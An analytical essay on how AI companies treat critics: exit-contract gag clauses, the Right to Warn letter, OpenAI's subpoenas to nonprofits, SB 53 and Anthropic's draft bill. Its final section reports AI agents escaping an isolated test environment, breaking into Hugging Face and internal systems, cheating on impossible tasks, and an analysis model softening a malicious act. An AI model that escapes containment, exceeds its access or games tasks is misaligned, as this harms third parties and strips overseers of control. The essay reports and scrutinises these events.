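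That gap explains much of what Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked for on 4 June. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protection would not help them, because it focuses on illegal conduct and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

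1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

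OpenAI had already done most of what the first request called for. The fourth request was much harder for any company to accept. The signers conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public, but until then they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public directly. In practice, the employee who wants to publish would decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. If she judges wrongly, the company can't undo the disclosure. A company could reasonably grant the first three requests and refuse the fourth, though it would then have to make the anonymous process good enough that staff rarely needed to go further.

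OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, which included many of its board members. The committee could hear complaints, but it wasn't the independent organisation the signers wanted.

The letter described no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raises the obvious objection in its title. The signers' complaint about the exit contracts was easy to verify because the documents had leaked. But outsiders had only the signers' word for the larger charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI, as Kokotajlo put it. The signers could answer that their confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a reader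 judge the charge. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that the May memo had not made current employees feel safe.

In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, whose powers extend to private companies that issue shares. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and made them waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. Such terms could breach the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

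The release that OpenAI used in 2024 gives mixed support to the complaint. One paragraph states that nothing in the contract stops the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency, so it appears she did not need consent to do so. But the same paragraph has her waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues a claim on her behalf. Lawyers might disagree about whether this includes a whistleblower reward, but a departing employee without a lawyer could easily think it does. Another paragraph requires her to promptly tell the human resources department about any court or agency order that compels her to speak. The complaint also concerned employment agreements, which may have had stricter terms.

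### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

The dispute at Google DeepMind grew out of military contracts. In May 2026 its workers sought union recognition, hoping to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using their research. Paul (2026) reports in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* that they also wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

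Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, objected to the clause in September. IBTimes UK reports that he raised it with the company in a formal protected disclosure and that, by his account, nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked at the company for three years, also resigned that month.

On 21 October Liguori gave an interview to the BBC, although her contract restricted her from doing so. Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military*, which reprints the BBC's story, quotes her as saying that the company's push into military AI "makes me feel ashamed to work at Google". Elsewhere she mentioned a classified Pentagon deal announced in April and Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The same day, Kirsch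 published the wording of his clause, which came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, and pointed out that it made no exception for protected disclosures.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and its AI principles. It also said that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation.

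Other British employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same term. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, the day *The Washington Post* published its report on the protest, a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires and removed the part that applied after employment ended. As of 5 November Google had not said whether it would amend existing contracts, which is what the protesting staff wanted.

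Publicity seems to have worked faster than the internal channel. Kirsch's formal disclosure produced no visible result in September, and the executive's promise came nine days after Kirsch and Liguori went public. The new terms are weaker evidence that publicity worked, because Google did not say when it changed them and may have done so before anyone complained publicly. They also apply only after someone leaves, so a new employee can still face a ban on criticism while she works there.

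OpenAI went further in 2024. It wrote to former employees individually to release them from their promise not to criticize the company, and they could keep the letter and show it to a lawyer. Google's assurance about existing contracts was an executive's message to staff. That assurance may still offer some protection, since a court might be reluctant to let Google sue somebody who had relied on it, but the clause remains in the contract.

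### Section 43J and why an unenforceable clause can still work

Section 43J voids British contract terms to the extent that they would prevent a protected disclosure. It covers settlements signed when an employee leaves as well as employment contracts, so an employer cannot avoid it by putting the ban in a settlement instead.

The rest of the clause survives, however. Suppose three former employees speak to a newspaper. The first, like the engineer who knew of a skipped safety test, has evidence of a danger to the public, so the law may well protect her. The second, like Kirsch, says that Google seems to have no power to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI. This is closer to information than to pure opinion, but a court would have to decide whether it tends to show a breach of the law or a danger. The third says that she is ashamed of her employer. She has disclosed no wrongdoing, so section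 43J does not protect her.

British law fairly readily protects reports to an employer or a designated regulator, but a worker who goes to the press must meet further conditions. She must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Google DeepMind's staff say they want to warn the public, the audience for which legal protection is hardest to get.

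These uncertainties explain how a clause can silence people even if a court would refuse to enforce it. If a former researcher thinks there is only a 5% chance that Google would sue her, and that defending the case would cost her £200,000, then speaking would cost her £10,000 on average. The benefit of a warning would go to everybody else, so staying quiet is the sensible choice for her, even if she expects to win. Many people also won't pay a lawyer to find out whether the clause is valid.

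Google's assurance should lower her estimate of the risk, but not to zero. As Spider's Web observes, promising not to use a term is different from removing it from the contract. Future managers could decide to use the term, and a person who leaves may want to work with Google again. Liguori told the BBC that people feared for their careers, and changing the contract would not entirely remove that fear.

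It's hard to say how much silence the clause has caused. Some current staff learned of it only after Liguori's interview, so it cannot have kept them quiet before then. Liguori and Kirsch knew about it and spoke anyway. The two employees who told *The Washington Post* that the clause stops people from speaking were anonymous because they feared the company's reaction, but most people who criticise a current employer to a reporter would want anonymity even without such a clause. The evidence that the contract kept people quiet is better at OpenAI, where the threat was specific, the sums were large, and most leavers who received the papers seem to have signed. Even there, nobody can count the criticisms that former employees would otherwise have made.

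### Loyalty and reputation

Employers have a serious argument for these clauses. A company gives its researchers salaries, equity, colleagues and access to its plans, and may fairly expect them not to use that access against it. Nobody has to join an AI company, and the people who do are among the most sought-after workers in the world and can read a contract before signing it.

Former staff can also be wrong or aggrieved. A researcher who lost an argument over resources may sincerely remember it as an argument about safety. Readers will probably believe her more than an outsider with the same evidence, because she worked at a prestigious company.

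The company then has difficulty replying. Her performance reviews are private, the minutes of the meeting may contain trade secrets, and other employees who attended may not want their names in the press. If it sues her, it looks like a bully and gives her claim more publicity. The company can avoid these problems by quietly getting her to promise in advance not to criticize it.

In an April 2025 court filing, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to support Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who was by then working at Anthropic, a direct competitor, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's practices. Altman had publicly denied knowing about the equity provision. To answer Markov fully, OpenAI might have had to release private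 messages and legal advice.

How much a company needs a special contract depends on what the law already covers. A company can sue for defamation if somebody publishes a false and damaging claim about it. English law is fairly generous to the company because the person who made the claim has to prove it true, although the company must show serious financial loss. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law protect the company's secrets even if the person revealing them has a good motive. The table shows what a non-disparagement clause adds, setting aside protected disclosures.

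| What a former employee publishes | Defamation law | Confidentiality | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the company skipped a safety test | Covers it | Usually does not | Covers it |
| Internal records of a test that the company did skip | Does not | Covers it | Covers it |
| A true, critical account of facts already in the press | Does not | Does not | Covers it |
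| An honest opinion that the company is reckless | Rarely covers it | Does not | Covers it |

The clause restricts additional speech only in the last two rows, which contain true statements and honest opinions that reveal nothing confidential. In the first two, it gives the company an easier remedy, since OpenAI could have taken back equity without proving that a statement was false. A company therefore cannot justify the clause by saying that critics are sometimes wrong, because it equally silences critics who are right.

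Loyalty is a better reason, but it mostly supports a ban that ends with the job. An employee can reasonably keep her complaints internal, or resign if she finds that intolerable. Google's terms for new hires are roughly consistent with that view. A lifetime ban is harder to defend, because the company keeps receiving her loyalty long after it stops paying her.

Companies do have difficulty replying to such criticism, and I don't think the law solves this. A company can answer in general terms, correct particular facts or invite an outside body to examine the records, but an unfair opinion from a well-known former employee will sometimes do damage that no reply can undo. However, the public also has an interest in these agreements, even though it isn't a party to them. An ordinary company that buys a former manager's silence about office politics does outsiders little harm, but when an AI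 company buys silence about whether its systems are dangerous, other people bear the risk.

The Right to Warn letter allowed for this difference by limiting its first request to criticism about risks. A company could grant that request and still bar former employees from discussing pay disputes or unpleasant managers. The limit would sometimes be hard to apply. The letter listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and it is unclear whether Liguori's objection to military contracts would count.

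Neither company made the loyalty argument when reporters asked about its clause. OpenAI said the language "doesn't reflect our values", and Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Neither pointed to a false accusation that the clause had prevented. They may have thought the argument weak, or decided that publicly defending the clause would hurt them more than dropping it.

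The argument is strongest when an agreement settles a dispute, both sides promise silence, and the employee receives money she had not already earned. OpenAI kept its mutual clauses in force in 2024 and did not say how many former employees they covered.

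## Nonprofit watchdogs and the companies' responses, 2025 to 2026

Nonprofit watchdogs have not signed anything like OpenAI's exit agreements, and they work mostly from public documents, so a company that dislikes their findings has no contract to enforce and usually no leak to complain about. It can still argue with them, ignore them or take them to court. In 2025 OpenAI drew several of them into a lawsuit that someone else had filed.

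### The subpoenas

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders in February 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. OpenAI was also restructuring its for-profit business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to approve the change. Several nonprofits campaigned against the restructuring. Some also supported SB 53, a California bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

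In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, which OpenAI also subpoenaed. The subpoenas were legal demands for evidence in OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, and parties to an American lawsuit can send them to people outside it. Calvin held back most of the story until California's governor had signed SB 53, the state's AI safety law, then published it on X on 10 October. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported his accusation that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

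Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the full list of nine requests, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces:

- Three concerned Musk alone. OpenAI wanted to know whether he had helped to set up Encode, given it money, or had a hand in an open letter about the restructuring.
- Two concerned dealings with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index and received $10 million from Musk in 2015.
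- One concerned bids to buy OpenAI, such as the $97.4 billion offer that Musk had made in February 2025.
- The other three were not limited to Musk or to any competitor. OpenAI asked for all of Encode's funding sources, with amounts and dates, and for every document about OpenAI's governance. It also asked for every document about SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on OpenAI.

The last request would have covered Calvin's private messages about the bill to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, while the legislature was still debating it.

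Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog called The Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. It did not mention SB 53 but demanded everything he had on OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said this amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. He wrote that he would have replied "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

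Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said lawyers ordinarily ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. The deputy worked for the law firm's usual delivery service, which had phoned Calvin in advance. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered comments to harmonise the bill with other standards.

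OpenAI made its comments in a letter to the governor's office, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international scheme such as the EU's code of practice. One can fairly call that harmonisation, but it could also have excused OpenAI and its main rivals from much of the bill.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, found a bigger problem with Kwon's account. Page was not neutral, since he had campaigned alongside several of the groups, but his point is easy to check. Three of the other nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, including The Midas Project, had filed no brief in the Musk case, but all three had campaigned against the restructuring. He added that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding.

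Kwon said that The Midas Project was one of several groups that had "suddenly" formed and backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston answered that his group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Counting back from October 2025, the group formed around March 2024, the month after Musk sued. Kwon was therefore roughly right about the timing, but that is weak evidence of who funded the group.

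OpenAI had a reason to ask about Musk, since it was accusing him of running a campaign against it. That explains most of the nine requests, but not the demand for every document about a state bill. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. That is plausible, but Kwon defended the wording after critics had pointed it out, so by October it was the company's position as well as its lawyers'.

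OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, also criticised the subpoenas, writing on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He contrasted them with the dispute over exit contracts, when the company had seen its mistake and corrected it. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. OpenAI did not apologise this time, and Kwon's second statement defended the subpoenas again.

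Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that insurance brokers refused to cover Johnston's group, The Midas Project. Johnston, the only source for the reason, blamed news coverage of the subpoena. He had encouraged some of that coverage by speaking out, but he could have avoided it only by saying nothing. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that unsettled leaders across the sector.

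The subpoenas produced little. Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing. Under federal rules, the side that wants the documents must then ask a judge to order their release, but Calvin says that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to discuss the rest, and that "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." A magistrate judge had already limited the company's wider search for evidence, ruling that discovery about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it would have to wait, as Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

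OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. In May 2026 a jury took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to *Мъск загуби делото срещу OpenAI* in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. His lawyer said they would appeal. The verdict depended on what Musk had known by 2021, so the nonprofits' funding was irrelevant to it.

### Suing a critic

A company that thinks a critic has lied can sue for defamation, but winning is harder in the United States than in England. When the subject is of public concern, American law generally makes the company prove that the statement is false. A prominent company must usually also show that the critic knew it was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. The law protects honest opinions based on disclosed facts. A careful watchdog should therefore win, but it may have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars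 first.

Some companies sue their critics. A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit that mainly burdens a critic with costs. California lets the defendant challenge such a suit early. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The company must then show that its claim has enough legal and factual merit to proceed. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and the company normally pays the critic's legal fees.

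The best-known recent example involves Musk's company X Corp., which runs the social network X. In 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published reports about hateful posts on the network. X sued the center that July, alleging that it had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts with automated software and had used somebody else's login to get into a commercial analytics tool. X did not sue for defamation. It sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it lost after the reports came out.

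A rule against automated collection can have a legitimate purpose, and a nonprofit has no general licence to break it. But X sought damages for advertisers' reactions to what the center had published. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, applying California's law to the state claims, and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He thought X wanted compensation for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation. X appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states.

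OpenAI's subpoenas were not SLAPPs in the strict sense, because OpenAI did not sue the nonprofits or ask them for damages. An objection letter also costs much less than defending a lawsuit. But California's early challenge works only against legal claims, so it does not help people who have only been subpoenaed. The nonprofits had to rely on the ordinary federal rule that a lawyer who issues a subpoena must avoid imposing an undue burden. Enforcing that rule means going to court at further expense, which is why Page called the subpoenas an effective tax on criticism.

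### Who funds the critics

X's lawyer had also suggested that X's competitors were funding the center, which the center denied. OpenAI raised the same suspicion about advocacy groups that criticized it. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the groups kept avoiding questions about who funded them and that some backers might hold stakes worth billions in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. On its website, OpenAI accuses Musk and his intermediaries of running a smear campaign.

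O'Leary's question is reasonable. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has ties to a funder of AI-risk campaigners and invested early in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He may well both care about safety and have a financial interest in OpenAI's troubles. But OpenAI pursued the question clumsily. It suspected one group of a link to Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which turned out to belong to an elderly couple.

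A watchdog's funding matters more when readers have to take its claim on trust, as with a forecast or an account of a private conversation. The speaker's financial interests are then a good reason to give the claim less weight. If a watchdog says that a published document contradicts a company's conduct, its funding matters less because anyone can read the document.

An AI company could also mislead the public with entirely true criticism by funding a group that investigated only its rivals. Readers would then think the funder was the best of the companies. The obvious test is whom the group criticises. Johnston's group said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Page says that all the subpoenaed groups he knew of had publicly criticised Musk, and in October 2026 Calvin attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic. None of this looks like the work of a front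 for one competitor. Stories that a group chose not to pursue are harder to detect.

A published list of large donors, with amounts, dates and any stakes they hold in AI companies, would answer O'Leary's question and help with the problem of selection. But it could not show whether a particular criticism was true, and it might scare off donors who fear retaliation. The US Supreme Court took that risk seriously in 2021, when it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. Companies have no general right to learn who funds their critics, so disclosure would mostly have to be voluntary, though groups that demand openness from AI companies have a weak case for refusing it themselves.

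Voluntary donor lists would also let nonprofits disclose their funders without revealing their sources. OpenAI's request for funding records could have revealed money from a competitor, while its requests for every document about governance and SB 53 could have revealed which of its former employees were sources.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project was soon testing SB 53, the law that the subpoenas had concerned. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance, so the state can now enforce promises that had been voluntary.

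In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning that it might be able to help cause serious cyber harm. The framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

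Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI and the watchdog disagreed about both the rule and the model.

| Question | The Midas Project and its supporters | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When must the safeguards be in place? | Whenever a model reaches high cybersecurity risk | Only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods |
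| Is the wording clear? | Calvin thought so, and the group said OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release | It is "ambiguous", and the safety report published with the model clarified what it meant |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI could not prove that it did not, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for working independently | No, according to indirect tests and the judgement of the company's own experts |

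The third question decides whether the duty applied only if OpenAI is right about the wording, because on the group's reading the cybersecurity rating alone was enough. OpenAI's evidence on that question was thin. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. This doesn't show that the model was dangerous, but it leaves the company deciding, on uncertain evidence, whether its own rule applied.

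OpenAI's concession that the wording was ambiguous helps its critics more than its denial helps the company. When a developer writes an unclear rule and explains it in the release documents, it has at least kept the public from knowing beforehand what it had promised. SB 53 lets companies choose and revise their own plans, so OpenAI could have changed the wording before the release. Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

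Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, and those penalties could reach millions of dollars. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The critics had found a discrepancy in public documents and reported it to the office, but they could not find out whether it was investigating.

Enforcement could also encourage companies to write vaguer promises, since they could be fined for breaking precise ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of detail, but The Midas Project can only complain about the wording a company chooses.

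### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, arguing that without it developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and published an essay and a proposed federal framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay and framework would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported that the company also told Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one.

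In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the text, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Wiblin describe it, the government would have to go through these steps to stop a model:

1. The Commerce Secretary would have to sign off personally on a detailed case that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model escaping its developer's control.
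2. The secretary would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.
3. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., would decide the case afresh, with no deference to the department.
4. If the judge agreed, the order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use. Independent evaluators would examine developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The government would not license the evaluators, and developers could pay them directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results.

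The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. Another clause listed the power of states to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it wasn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written the states would have kept that power. Like Wiblin, most readers would struggle to see why the drafters included the clause unless they meant to remove the power.

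Calvin was "viscerally angry". He said that the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does, and that it required judges to weigh the harm to the developer but not the danger on the other side. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, also thought the draft too weak. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, was more favorable. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He thought that keeping auditors in place continuously, as the draft would, was an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan House bill. But he found the draft weaker than that act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new rules. He also warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and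 least bothersome audits.

David Sacks criticized the draft from the other side, saying it would treat more systems as frontier models and could hurt start-ups across Silicon Valley. Anthropic's June framework had covered only companies that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups would meet those thresholds.

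Anthropic had reason to fear giving the government unchecked power. The Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Even Wiblin, who thought the draft was misguided, accepted that officials hostile to the company might use a broad shutdown power to extract political concessions. He suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court. This is sensible because the judge would still guard against abuse, but a passive or friendly Commerce Secretary could no longer block every case.

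Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces most of his statement. Cimino said that Anthropic had turned its June ideas into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them in that form, and had shared the result with a few congressional offices. He defended three of its main features:

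- **State law.** The bill would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and to apply their ordinary liability law. Where the wording was unclear, it favoured the states.
- **Halting a model.** A court should be able to act quickly, as it can over urgent workplace dangers, but the government could abuse a power this large, so a judge should apply a meaningful standard.
- **The threshold.** Anthropic had taken the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California law.

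The workplace comparison supports using a court, since American safety officials must ask a judge to stop an imminent danger, but it does not justify the extra burdens that Calvin and Wiblin described. The point about the threshold is weaker still. SB 53 uses those figures to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan to prevent, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could step in. By the time a danger worth planning for years ahead becomes imminent, it may be too late for a court to help much.

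Cimino also pointed out that the draft let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model. Mowshowitz, otherwise scathing, called this a big improvement on earlier rules. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the text to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut its models down, and would reconsider the risk threshold. It was also working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. He conceded that the bar for halting a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

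Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak, at least as fast as OpenAI retreated over its exit contracts. But a promise to revise a draft is weaker evidence of influence than OpenAI's retreat, which gave former employees something they could use immediately. Some of the changes may also have already been in progress, as Cimino said of the rules on incidents and evaluators.

The leak gave critics time to respond to the bill. Congress would have examined it in public if a member had introduced it, but Mowshowitz feared that supporters would try to pass such a bill in the short session after the November elections, when critics would have had little time. The private circulation was not improper, since legislators routinely see drafts from companies before anybody else does.

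The concessions did not resolve the main complaint. By Wiblin's account, Anthropic had not offered to let states halt training or deployment themselves, and Amodei attributed the episode to poor communication. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reported that the company had published no final revision by 22 October. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

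## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the resignations that followed

Anthropic's draft bill would have let AI companies pay the independent evaluators who examined them. When the draft leaked, Anthropic and OpenAI were already negotiating with evaluators over what outsiders could see and publish. An incident at OpenAI that summer had made the question urgent.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Copies of the models working on their own, called AI agents, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

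### How the inquiry came about

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and would publish a technical report. A week later METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, published a proposal for how independent researchers should investigate such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents had tried to deceive anyone. It also wanted them to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take months, but said a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

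OpenAI agreed on 29 July to a narrower investigation than METR had proposed. That evening two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, started work at OpenAI's offices. METR's post and the agreement came only a day apart, so the two sides had probably been talking already. The public request may not have caused the investigation, but it shaped it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions the investigators set out to answer, six of which closely resemble questions in the proposal.

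OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer was largely yes. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the required method, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, and it also moves some of the blame away from OpenAI.

The agreement left out the harder parts of METR's proposal. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were also out of scope.

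### What the investigators saw and what they could not

The investigators' visit to OpenAI was supposed to last two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that the data had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. By the end they had spent six days there and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also talked at some length to nine OpenAI researchers.

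The investigators could partly check OpenAI's claim that their collection was complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. A journalist with a handful of leaked transcripts could not have done this check.

Some things remained closed to them:

- They could not run the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
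- They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could ask for more data and often got it.
- Their period ended on 13 July, although agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure in the following days.
- OpenAI told them that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, but they had no mandate to check whether that was really the first time.

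METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators needed the models because they had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model. METR acknowledged the problem, reporting that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading and had once described a plainly malicious act in misleadingly mild terms. METR found no case of Sol lying to it but could not rule that out.

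### Who could change the report

OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also withheld some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR said that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

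The company's comments went beyond redaction, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR said in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and had been aware that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

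That footnote is unusually honest, but it doesn't show which sentences would have been harsher. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay that one of the investigators published the same week, gives a hint. It calls the affair "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. The joint report is much more restrained, though personal essays are usually blunter than reports with three authors and two institutions behind them.

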